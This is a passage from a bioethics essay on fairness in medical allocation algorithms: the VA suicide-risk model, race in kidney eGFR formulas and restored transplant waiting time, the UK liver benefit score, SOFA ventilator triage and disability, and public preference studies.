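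Men have a higher suicide rate, so someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible has a reason to use sex as an input. But being in a high-risk group is different from being in need. According to *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk*, the 1% of patients with the highest scores account for 10% of suicides. Their risk is ten times the average, yet nine in ten deaths occur among other patients. A widow and a widower may be in equal distress, but the model would rank the widower higher because widowed men die by suicide more often on average. Sexual trauma is also a group statistic when a model uses it, but it happened to the patient herself, and a clinician can help her with it.

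Government Executive (2024) reported that the VA was considering new variables for women, including pregnancy, endometriosis, sexual trauma and partner violence. A revised model took effect in 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the revised model includes trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, but does not mention sex being removed. Distributive justice and relational fairness both support the additions, which may help the VA find more women at risk and which respond to women's complaint that the VA had overlooked them.

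Removing race is more contentious, as it was for the formulas that estimate kidney function. If White veterans are at higher risk than otherwise similar veterans, a model without race may miss some who will die by suicide. A distributive theorist would want to know how many suicides each version predicts in each group before approving the change. A relational theorist might approve it anyway, so that no veteran waits behind another because of race, but would have to justify that choice to the families of any veterans the new model missed.

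## Repair of past injustice, and race in kidney allocation

Kidney specialists disputed the use of race in their own formulas several years before the VA revised its model. The standard formulas gave Black patients a better score for kidney function than White patients with the same blood test result, which kept some Black patients from moving up the waiting list for a transplant. The American transplant system has since banned these formulas and ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time that affected patients lost. This is an attempt to repair harm an algorithm has already done, unlike changing the target of a care-management algorithm, which helps future patients.

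### How the formula delayed Black patients

Measuring how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood is slow and expensive, so doctors usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. This estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute, and a lower number means worse kidney function. Muscular people produce more creatinine, so the formulas use age and sex as rough guides to muscle. The older formulas also multiplied Black patients' results by a race coefficient of about 1.16 to 1.21, because in the studies behind them, Black participants' kidneys filtered faster on average than those of other participants with the same creatinine. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but later research did not support it.

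American adults on the kidney waiting list start building up waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or less or when they start regular dialysis. Dialysis counts from the first day, even if the patient joins the list later, but a low eGFR normally counts only once the patient has registered. According to the federal court opinion in *Dexter Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw), each day of waiting adds 1/365 of a point to a candidate's score, and waiting time is the main factor in ranking candidates for a compatible kidney.

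Take a 50-year-old man with 3.6 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood. For men with creatinine above 0.9, a widely used formula from 2009 and its race-free replacement from 2021 are:

- 2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, times 1.159 if the patient is Black
- 2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

His creatinine is four times 0.9. If he is White, the 2009 formula gives 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or about 18.6. If he is Black, that formula multiplies the result by 1.159 and gives 21.5. The 2021 formula gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.733, or about 19.7, whatever his race.

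| | 2009, White patient | 2009, Black patient | 2021, any patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR at a creatinine of 3.6 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Under the 2009 formula, the White man could start accumulating waiting time at once, but the Black man had to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. If it fell by 2 a year, he would reach the threshold about 16 months after a White man whose kidneys were failing at the same rate. The 2021 formula removes this gap partly by raising the White man's estimate, so some White patients now qualify slightly later than before.

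The delay matters because patients do best if they get a transplant before dialysis or soon after starting it. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes Craig Merritt, who spent four hours in a dialysis chair three days a week and, after three years, wondered whether he would die waiting. He did not know that a formula had made it harder for Black patients to get on the transplant waiting list.

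### Restoring the lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the waiting list, which the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) manages under a federal contract. In July 2022, OPTN prohibited hospitals from using race-based eGFR for transplant candidates. The ban did not help people whose waiting time had already started late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that its board unanimously approved a remedy in December 2022, effective January 2023. Hospitals had a year to look for Black candidates with an old eGFR result that was above 20 with the race coefficient but 20 or less without it, and to request an earlier starting date for them. Hospitals must still check every new candidate.

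In September 2011, Dexter Welch, the plaintiff in the court case, had a test result of 23 with the coefficient and 19 without it. He began dialysis in April 2018, and his waiting time was originally counted from then. In late 2023 his hospital found the old result, and UNOS credited him with the 2,417 days between the test and the start of dialysis, worth 6.62 points. But he had been too ill for a transplant since October 2022, so the points could not get him a kidney.

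By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each. An early monitoring report for OPTN, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023), found that a quarter of the registrations gained 0.9 years or less, while one gained 16.4 years.

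HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises the main study of the policy's effects, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. They followed transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when it began, then gradually fell. Among all other candidates, the rate showed no significant jump and fell at the same pace. Something else that happened at about the same time could explain the jump, but only if it helped Black candidates and hardly anyone else.

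It is harder to see an effect from the ban on the old formulas. Howell found that the share of new Black candidates who qualified through dialysis fell from 61% to 55% in the following year, which suggests more were qualifying earlier, through blood tests. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose only from 28.5% to 29.5%. Fewer Black candidates died while waiting, but deaths fell in every other group too.

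Many Black candidates have gained no waiting time. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the year after the policy began. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 patients whom one hospital had identified as eligible, of whom 109 received extra time. The hospital could not find the needed laboratory records for 104 others, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died.

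Like the care-management score, the kidney policy can fail people who rarely saw a doctor, because it can't help those who have no record of early tests. The coefficient may not have harmed some of them, since no doctor was monitoring their kidneys when it would have mattered. They still lost the chance to join the list early, and OPTN's policy doesn't make up for that. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports a study's similar conclusion that changing the formula is unlikely to be enough for health equity.

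### Who bears the cost

A kidney that goes to one candidate can't go to another, but in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, a physician named Garimella emphasises that correcting the injustice did not take transplants away from other people. The study supports this only in part. Black patients were 31% of the candidates, so even if all their extra transplants had used kidneys that would otherwise have gone to other candidates, the others would have lost only about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. Growth in supply could easily hide a loss of that size. Howell's figures show that American hospitals did about 10% more kidney transplants in the year to July 2023 than in the year before. Other candidates may therefore have received kidneys as often as before, but less often than they would have without the policy.

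This doesn't mean they have a good complaint. Suppose a White woman began building up waiting time in January 2020. A Black man on the same list would have begun in January 2019, but the coefficient delayed him until June 2020. Restoring his time puts him ahead of her. She loses a place she had only because the hospital had miscounted his waiting time, much as someone might have to give back money that a bank paid into the wrong account. She did nothing wrong, but she was never entitled to be ahead of him.

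For a distributive theorist, this argument depends on whether waiting time should matter. Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served, and someone maximising total benefit would consider how long patients were likely to live with the kidney rather than how long they had waited. But as long as the transplant system ranks people by waiting time, it should count everyone's time in the same way. A prioritarian may also see a long wait as a rough sign of a worse life, since many candidates spend it on dialysis.

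The policy can also give people more waiting time than they lost because of the coefficient. Welch's hospital did not begin to register him until 2019. A White patient who had scored 19 in 2011 but had not been registered would have received no waiting time for the years before dialysis. Because Welch is Black, the policy counts those years from the date of the test. Its defenders can reply that a doctor who saw a score of 23 had less reason to refer him, so the coefficient may have caused the late registration. That is plausible for many patients, but nobody can show it for each one. A luck egalitarian would add that a White patient whose doctor was slow to refer him also lost years through no fault of his own.

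OPTN had to choose between giving some patients too much waiting time and asking all of them to prove what a doctor would have done ten years earlier. Requiring that proof would have excluded most of the people the coefficient had harmed, so the more generous rule seems better. Extending it to anyone with an old score of 20 or less would be even more equal, but it would no longer repair the damage done by the coefficient, because Black patients would move up less if everyone gained time.

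Other patients move down the list, while the organisations that used or permitted the formula lose nothing. Patients have tried to make them pay through the courts. Reuters had counted at least ten lawsuits against UNOS by October 2024 (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*). In one of them, *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2024), Randall says that the hospital called him in for a transplant in December 2022, and that he waited 17 hours without food or drink before learning that he was only the reserve and the kidney had gone to someone else. He argues that with the correct waiting time he would have received that kidney or an earlier one.

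Randall has since had a transplant, so the judge dismissed his request for an order against the defendants. She let him continue his claim against UNOS under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal funding. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that in February she was still considering whether he could sue on behalf of thousands of others. In Welch's case, a different judge rejected the Title VI claim against UNOS but allowed some other claims to continue.

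UNOS asked a court in September 2026 to dismiss a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals should calculate eGFR, as Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports. Earlier that year, a judge in Georgia had refused to dismiss a Black veteran's suit against UNOS, according to Law360. UNOS's argument shows how hard it can be to find a wrongdoer in a case of structural injustice. Laboratories applied a standard formula, doctors relied on the laboratories, and UNOS ranked patients by the results. But the organisation that sets the threshold can also decide which measurements it will accept, as OPTN did in 2022. OPTN's earlier silence allowed hospitals to keep using the race coefficient, which a medical article cited in Randall's complaint had questioned in 2011.

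### Race in the remedy

Hospitals have to classify candidates by race to undo the effects of an earlier racial classification. Poff (2025) explains in a briefing to OPTN's board, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, that race is the first criterion for restored waiting time, and that a hospital would not evaluate the eligibility of a candidate registered as White. A critic could call this racial discrimination in the allocation of a scarce organ.

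Conservative campaigners have made that charge against a related policy. America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, petitioned against IOTA, a federal payment scheme for transplant hospitals. In a message archived by Political Emails, the group argues that considering equity will lead hospitals to pass over a patient who urgently needs a kidney for someone who can wait longer. Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices* quotes the group as conceding that the scheme's health equity plans had become voluntary. The government has since revised the scheme. Under the new rule, as quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026), allocation "should not be made on the basis of race". Neither the petition nor the rule was aimed at the restoration of waiting time, but anyone who accepted that principle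 without exceptions would have to oppose the restoration too.

The campaigners' example doesn't describe restored time very well. A Black candidate gains time under the policy only if they have an old test result on which the coefficient would have made the difference. Many Black candidates have no such result, and the points depend on each person's own dates.

OPTN could try to avoid mentioning race by restoring time to anyone whose eGFR a laboratory had multiplied. This would match the injury better, especially for people of mixed ancestry whom a laboratory had recorded as Black and a transplant hospital had not. But laboratories often printed both figures, and the records may not show which one the doctor used. When they don't, the patient's recorded race is the best remaining evidence. The race-neutral rule would also help nearly the same people and disadvantage others just as much, so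 anyone who objects to that disadvantage should object to both rules.

Relational egalitarians judge each classification by how it treats people. UNOS now describes race as a social construct and an unreliable proxy for genetic difference. In its notice, it points out that eGFR calculators offered only two answers, "Black" and "Not Black", which left no place for people of mixed race. Kong would call the formula reifying because it treated a social category as a fact about the body. On Hellman's account, the developers' good intentions would not settle whether the formula was demeaning. David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, told The Markup that people had seen such tools as progressive and as a way of doing well by Black patients, but had not checked carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

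Restoring time has a different meaning, because the transplant system is admitting that it miscounted. In WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*, Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, calls it an attempt at restorative justice. Anderson's imaginary letters are a useful test of the difference. A letter offering a patient extra points because Black people are unfortunate would be patronising, whereas one explaining that the network had started counting his waiting time 16 months late, and had now corrected the error, would treat him as someone with a right to an accurate count.

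How hospitals carry out the policy can still undermine this message. In 2025, OPTN's minority affairs committee proposed that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race. It rejected suggestions to require extra verification, and it shared commenters' concern that hospitals might exclude people with multi-ethnic backgrounds. A clerk who questioned whether a candidate was really Black would insult him while trying to help him. The committee also wanted hospitals to tell every candidate whether they had found a qualifying record. Without that notice, a patient whose record was missing might never know that he had lost waiting time or that he should look for the record.

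### Accuracy and equal risk

Some kidney specialists resisted removing race because they thought it would make the estimates worse. MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction* reports their concern that doctors would overestimate how severe some patients' kidney disease was. An overestimate could help a patient join a transplant list, but it could also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or lower its dose. In 2020 Levey and coauthors proposed a "more cautious approach" of telling patients about the use of race and accommodating those who did not want to identify themselves by race.

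The objection has some support from Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 formula and compared estimates with direct measurements. The 2009 formula typically overestimated Black patients' filtration by about 4 and was nearly right for everyone else. The 2021 formula typically underestimates filtration by about 4 for Black patients and overestimates it by about 4 for others. These are medians across people with all levels of kidney function, so the errors near the threshold of 20 may well be smaller. Deleting the coefficient from the 2009 formula would have been less accurate for Black patients, underestimating their filtration by about 7.

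The new formula is less accurate for most people, and the gap between the groups is larger than before. But the old formula erred in a direction that kept Black patients off the waiting list. The new formula's remaining error tends to let Black patients qualify slightly before others whose kidneys filter equally well. A distributive theorist who wants equal treatment for equal kidney function should be dissatisfied with both formulas. A prioritarian might accept the new error if it helps patients who are worse off in other ways.

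David Kent, Keren Ladin and Kenrik Duru defend using race as an input for some allocation decisions in *Equal treatment for equal risk*, a 2022 STAT essay about the shortage of Covid-19 treatments during the Omicron wave. They argue that leaving race out of the risk calculation treats Black and White people unequally because it ignores causes of risk that are more common among Black people. Suppose a score without race gives a Black patient and a White patient the same 6% risk of going to hospital, but 8% of Black patients with that score go to hospital and 5% of White patients do. The score is not calibrated across the groups, so Black patients will wait behind White patients who are in less danger.

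New York adopted a policy of this kind, which listed "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor because of longstanding inequities. The bioethicist John Lantos notes that a lawsuit soon followed. Relational egalitarians could also be uneasy about the policy, since it sorts patients by race. But New York attributed the extra risk to how society had treated people, whereas defenders of the kidney coefficient usually attributed a difference in blood tests to Black people's bodies. Hellman's account allows us to judge the policy and the coefficient differently for this reason.

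Equal treatment at equal risk is harder to apply to kidneys, because its implications depend on which risk the hospital means. If the hospital is estimating filtration, race belongs in the formula only if it makes the estimate more accurate for the people competing for organs, and the 2009 coefficient overcorrected. The hospital could instead mean the risk of kidney failure. Stanford Health Policy reports that Black patients with chronic kidney disease are three times as likely as White patients to progress to kidney failure. If that difference holds among patients with the same eGFR, the principle would support listing Black patients earlier, whereas the coefficient listed them later.

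Kent, Ladin and Duru also separate allocation from decisions that a patient makes with her doctor. According to the Greenwall Foundation's summary of their research, *A Rubric for Algorithmic Fairness for Predictive Analytics in Healthcare*, different considerations of fairness are important in each. A patient deciding whether to take a drug can look at estimates made with and without race and choose which to rely on. She can't make that choice on a transplant list, because her estimate affects when other people get a kidney.

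A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In 2024, OPTN removed race from its index of donor kidney quality, which had for years rated kidneys from Black donors as worse, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* (2024). But The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity, and it reports that many doctors and hospitals are fighting to keep such adjustments. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that even the 2021 kidney formula has been adopted unevenly.

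Replacing race with a better measurement would avoid much of this conflict. Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does, and Levey and coauthors had already suggested using it. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free formula using both cystatin C and creatinine was more accurate than one using either alone, with smaller differences between Black patients and others. A hospital that orders both tests for everyone near the threshold can estimate kidney function more accurately without asking whether the patient is Black. It has to pay for the second test, but that expense is minor compared with the harm of putting someone in the wrong place on the list.

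## Capacity to benefit, and the place of age and disability

American kidney candidates move up the list mainly by waiting, whereas the United Kingdom ranks most adults who need a liver by how much a transplant would help them. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, introduced this system in 2018. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the system aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can favour different patients, since someone who would die within weeks may gain fewer years from a liver than someone who could wait for another.

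### A five-year limit

The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between how long a patient is predicted to live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two statistical models behind it from national records and describe them in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. According to NHSBT's *National liver offering roadshow presentation*, the score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

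Both predictions stop after five years, so if a patient would live for thirty years with a new liver, the score counts only five of them. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to the developers not having longer follow-up data readily available.

| | Aged 62 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
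| Survival with a transplant | 12 years | 30 years |
| Full gain | 11 years | 27 years |
| Gain within 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Gain within 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Gain within 20 years | 11 years | 17 years |

The younger patient would gain far more, but the five-year score ranks the older one first. Doubling the window to ten years wouldn't change the order. Only a window longer than 14 years would, and records that long describe patients whose doctors used older methods.

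Real gains do not fall steadily with age. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates the gain at 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These estimates also count survival only up to a fixed point, so they understate young patients' gains. They suggest that a longer window would do more to lower the priority of the oldest patients than to put the youngest first.

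Age has a much stronger effect on the British score, which favours older patients. At the Edinburgh transplant unit, patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures. The score's models predicted median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, predicted survival was almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because most patients in both groups survive nearly the whole five years. The median score was therefore 1,317 for older patients and 706 for younger ones. An older patient could reach a score that made an offer likely before being ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become urgently ill to reach such a score.

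Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, because predicted survival after one is about the same for almost everyone. The score is therefore close to a rule of urgency, which Persad and colleagues reject for organs because the shortage never ends. Someone who wants to maximise years of life should also object to the score, and a defender of fair innings has even more reason to.

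The argument for the score is that it protects people who would otherwise die waiting. After it was introduced, death rates on the list became about equal across age groups and short-term deaths fell, but the longer-term results are less impressive. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the score was introduced. NHSBT began sharing livers nationally at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the score's effect.

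Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap later grew to 156 days. A patient group predicted this problem in 2015, when it told the developers that a five-year limit would understate what younger patients gain, and that long waits deprive them of careers and families.

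The relational complaint is about what happened when patients asked about the score. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose case the Financial Times investigated, discovered the score by accident. Officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it, and neither she nor her doctors could appeal it. She eventually worked out how it treated her age from a web calculator built by a surgeon who had studied it. This treatment would have been objectionable even if the score had put her first.

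### What NHSBT has changed

NHSBT updated the models in October 2022, which mainly helped patients with liver cancer. The original score had predicted that, all else being equal, patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients without cancer. For three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through this score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers fitted separate models to two quite different groups of patients. In May 2023, NHSBT also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

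A wider review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to its September 2025 draft on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. The draft recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted variable, that a need-based score include quality of life, and that patients be able to appeal. It also proposed a tool for calculating scores. The charity complained that some changes NHSBT had already agreed to had still not been implemented after more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that implementation would come next.

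Removing age from the formula would stop it from giving different scores to two patients who differ only in age. But the five-year limit would still disadvantage patients of any age whose disease kills slowly, because the extra years they would gain fall outside the window. Narayanan and colleagues also consider better data and an explicit constraint on the ages of recipients. An advantage of the constraint is that someone would have to state which distribution of ages is fair.

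NHSBT has openly made such a choice for hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that from December 2026 children will often get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts. Urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, and NHSBT expects the change to increase children's heart transplants by a third.

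### Organ failure scores in the pandemic

Hospitals had much less time to plan in early 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, recalls that Italian doctors proposed age limits, which drew a hostile response. British doctors, who thought an age limit might be unlawful, instead used "frailty", which Savulescu regards as a proxy for patients' chance of survival, length of life and quality of life.

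Many American plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from zero to four, with a higher total meaning a sicker patient. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) converted this total into one to four priority points. It added two points for a serious illness that would substantially affect long-term survival, or four for one likely to cause death within a year. Patients with the fewest points would get ventilators first.

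In March 2020, disability organisations complained to the federal health department's civil rights office about plans in several states. An old Alabama plan listed severe intellectual disability as a reason someone might be a poor candidate for a ventilator. The office closed that case in April after Alabama withdrew the criteria.

SOFA doesn't exclude anyone by diagnosis, but it can count a lasting disability as acute illness. Its brain component uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which assigns up to five of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert man who has never been able to speak gets one of those five points and a total of 11, so he gets two SOFA points for brain failure. If his other organs account for four points, his SOFA total is six when it should be four. Under White and Lo's framework, this adds one priority point, although his chance of survival hasn't changed. If he also has a serious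 illness that adds two points, his priority total rises from three to four, and he drops out of the highest priority group. Later settlements with other states called for reasonable adjustments to scoring tools, which is the right remedy by both distributive and relational standards.

The SOFA score may also overstate Black patients' risk of death. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, of whom 27,644 were Black. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients. In a simulation, it wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. It was also a fairly weak predictor for everyone, ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived only about 68% of the time.

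Creatinine, the blood measurement used in the disputed kidney formulas, is part of the problem. SOFA adds points for high creatinine even if a patient has had kidney disease for years, and Black Americans have higher rates of kidney disease. The racial gap narrowed when Ashana and colleagues left creatinine out of the score.

In *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm*, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) found no link between race or ethnicity and priority scores among more than 1,000 patients at two hospitals during the pandemic. This is reassuring about those hospitals, but it doesn't show that the score was equally accurate for each group. Two groups can have the same average score even if the score exaggerates one group's risk of dying.

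### Savulescu's ethical algorithm

Savulescu wants such rules to state their values openly. He adapts Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Savulescu's collective version also includes the public's judgments:

1. Researchers collect difficult cases and find out what people think about them, through interviews, citizens' juries, surveys or online experiments.
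2. They apply a wide range of ethical theories to the same cases.
3. Where theory and public opinion disagree, they revise one or the other until the two cohere.
4. They arrange the resulting values in a decision tree that others can inspect and amend.

The tree for ventilators, which Savulescu designed with Dominic Wilkinson and others, has one compulsory stage, meant to save as many people as possible. Doctors compare how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long each would need it. If there still aren't enough ventilators, a health service can choose among further stages, such as maximising QALYs, holding a lottery, or considering age, responsibility, social value or historical injustice.

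The compulsory stage requires doctors to combine the two facts. Suppose one group of patients has an 80% chance of survival with six weeks on a ventilator, and another has a 30% chance with two weeks. Nobody in either group would survive without one. If new patients keep arriving, one ventilator saves an average of 0.8 people from the first group over six weeks, or 0.9 from the second. A hospital that compared only chances of survival would choose the first group, which is the wrong choice by its own standard. To combine the two facts, doctors also have to predict how long each patient will need the machine, which is hard on the first day.

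Savulescu defends saving the greatest number using John Taurek's case, in which a rescuer can reach either one sailor or five. Taurek would toss a coin, giving everyone a 50% chance. In a survey by Savulescu and colleagues, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five. Utilitarians would do the same. A self-interested person who didn't know which sailor she was would also agree, because saving the five gives her a five in six chance of living.

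This agreement adds little independent support, because the argument from ignorance has utilitarianism's answer built into it. A person who is equally likely to be any of the six and cares only about her own survival will choose whatever saves the most people. Rawls himself rejected this way of reasoning about unknown positions. Saving the five may still be right, but the main support for it is the survey and the intuition behind it.

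When the theories disagree, the method gives less help. Suppose a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years. Savulescu reports that the public strongly prefers to save the younger one. Utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either, and under Harris's fair innings argument they have equal claims. Savulescu sides with the public, arguing that the younger patient has had less life and so deserves more, but he admits that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition when they conflict. He also says that he and his colleagues did not try to reconcile theory with public values when they designed the ventilator tree. They made saving the greatest number compulsory because the public strongly preferred it and it seemed the least controversial value. The tree is therefore better evidence that one can write such values down clearly than that the full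 method produces the right ones.

### The disability objection

Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator, and each will live 20 more years with one. One of them has a lasting disability with a quality weight of 0.6. The distributive argument against using QALYs to choose between them goes as follows:

1. Both patients want to live, and treatment would give them the same number of years.
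2. A hospital that maximises QALYs counts those years as 12 for the disabled patient and 20 for the other, so it saves the other.
3. The difference comes from a condition that the disabled patient did not choose and that the ventilator won't change.
4. It is unfair to weaken someone's claim to life because of bad luck she already has to live with.
5. The hospital therefore treats her unfairly.

Harris calls this double jeopardy. He also has a more direct argument for the conclusion that doesn't depend on luck. He thinks the value of a life is the value it has for the person living it, so two people who equally want to live have lives equally worth saving.

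A relational egalitarian can object without saying anything about the size of anyone's loss:

1. To treat people as equals, a public institution must not rank some people's lives as less worth saving than others'.
2. A hospital that uses quality weights to decide who survives ranks lives in this way.
3. It thereby wrongs disabled people, even those who get a ventilator because there happen to be enough.

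The relational argument applies to a published rule even if the rule never causes a disabled person to lose her place, while the distributive argument also protects a patient with a painful condition that carries no stigma and that nobody outside the hospital knows about.

Defenders of QALYs will deny the second relational premise. They can argue, as Chappell does, that a hospital comparing benefits still gives everyone's interests equal weight. This reply works well when the hospital compares two treatments for pain, but it is less convincing when the benefit is survival, because the hospital then discounts the whole of a disabled patient's remaining life. She can reasonably take that as a judgment about her life, whatever the designers meant.

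Savulescu replies that quality must matter at some point, since nobody would reasonably give a permanently unconscious patient an equal claim to an organ. Harris can agree about that case, because the patient no longer has a life that she values. It doesn't follow that blindness or paralysis should lower a patient's priority. Savulescu thinks there is a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed people equal consideration, because they report being as happy as others once they have adapted. If that is right, much of the loss assigned to these disabilities is an error in the quality weights. He leaves many other disabilities in a "grey zone".

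Setting every weight to one would create a different problem. A year with a disability would count as much as a year without it, so curing the disability would not in itself add any QALYs. Patients may want such an improvement to count. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks NHSBT to consider quality of life when it offers livers, because a disease can ruin years of a patient's life without bringing her close to death. Poor quality of life strengthens a patient's claim here because a transplant could improve it, whereas in the ventilator case it weakens her claim because it will remain after treatment. A health service can consistently count relief from suffering as a benefit while refusing to consider a patient's remaining disability when deciding whether to save her.

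If hospitals ignored benefit, more people would die. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators, ten patients with an 80% chance of survival and ten with a 20% chance, and nobody will survive without a ventilator. Treating the first group saves eight people on average, while a lottery among all twenty saves five. If disabled patients are more common in the second group, they will get fewer ventilators under the first policy, but three more people will die on average under the lottery. A relational egalitarian can accept the difference in access if the hospital has measured each patient's chances of survival accurately and would apply the same rule to anyone.

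Dropping quality weights sacrifices much less. If all twenty patients have the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, choosing among them by lottery loses no lives or years of life, even if half of them are disabled. The objection is therefore strongest against quality weights and weakest against using the chance of surviving treatment. The objection to counting length of life falls between the two, because some disabilities shorten life, and ignoring that would lose years of life without necessarily losing lives.

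Doctors can also be too pessimistic about disabled patients' chances. Savulescu cites a study of major American centres that found only 26 children with Down's syndrome listed for heart transplants between 1992 and 2020. These children's results were comparable to those of other children. The centres may have listed only the healthiest children with Down's syndrome, but the results still show that the diagnosis alone does not prove a poor outcome.

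### What the public prefers

Survey respondents generally support giving some weight to benefit. In several studies by Savulescu and colleagues, people preferred to save patients who had a better chance of survival, would live longer, were younger or would need the treatment for less time. Most chose a coin toss only when patients' prospects were very close, such as a 49% chance of survival against 51%.

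People find it harder to agree when they have to discuss their reasons. For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020) held six group discussions with 31 people in Hanover. Participants wanted organs to go to patients who needed them urgently and were likely to do well, but no group settled how to choose when those aims conflicted. Some suggested rolling dice. Participants were most uncomfortable arguing about whether heavy drinkers should have lower priority. They did not want sex, wealth or family responsibilities to affect who received an organ.

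Such evidence is useful for choosing between rules that are already defensible. Organ donation depends on the public's willingness to give, so NHSBT has a practical reason to find out how much weight people think youth should have. The answer may vary by country. Savulescu notes that people in East Asian societies show no preference for saving the young. But 31 volunteers, most of them recruited through a health education programme, don't represent the German public, and the researchers excluded transplant patients.

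Even a perfect survey couldn't show that a preference is fair. The people in Savulescu's studies also preferred to save patients without disabilities over patients with them. Maximising QALYs often favours the same patients, so agreement between a theory and public opinion would, by itself, support the rule that disabled people object to. Savulescu accepts that preferences need an ethical justification, and Harris thinks they should not affect who lives. Disabled people are a minority in most samples, so a hospital that adopted the majority's preference could truthfully say it had consulted the public, even though the people it placed last had almost no influence over the rule.

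## Like treatment of like patients, and language models in triage

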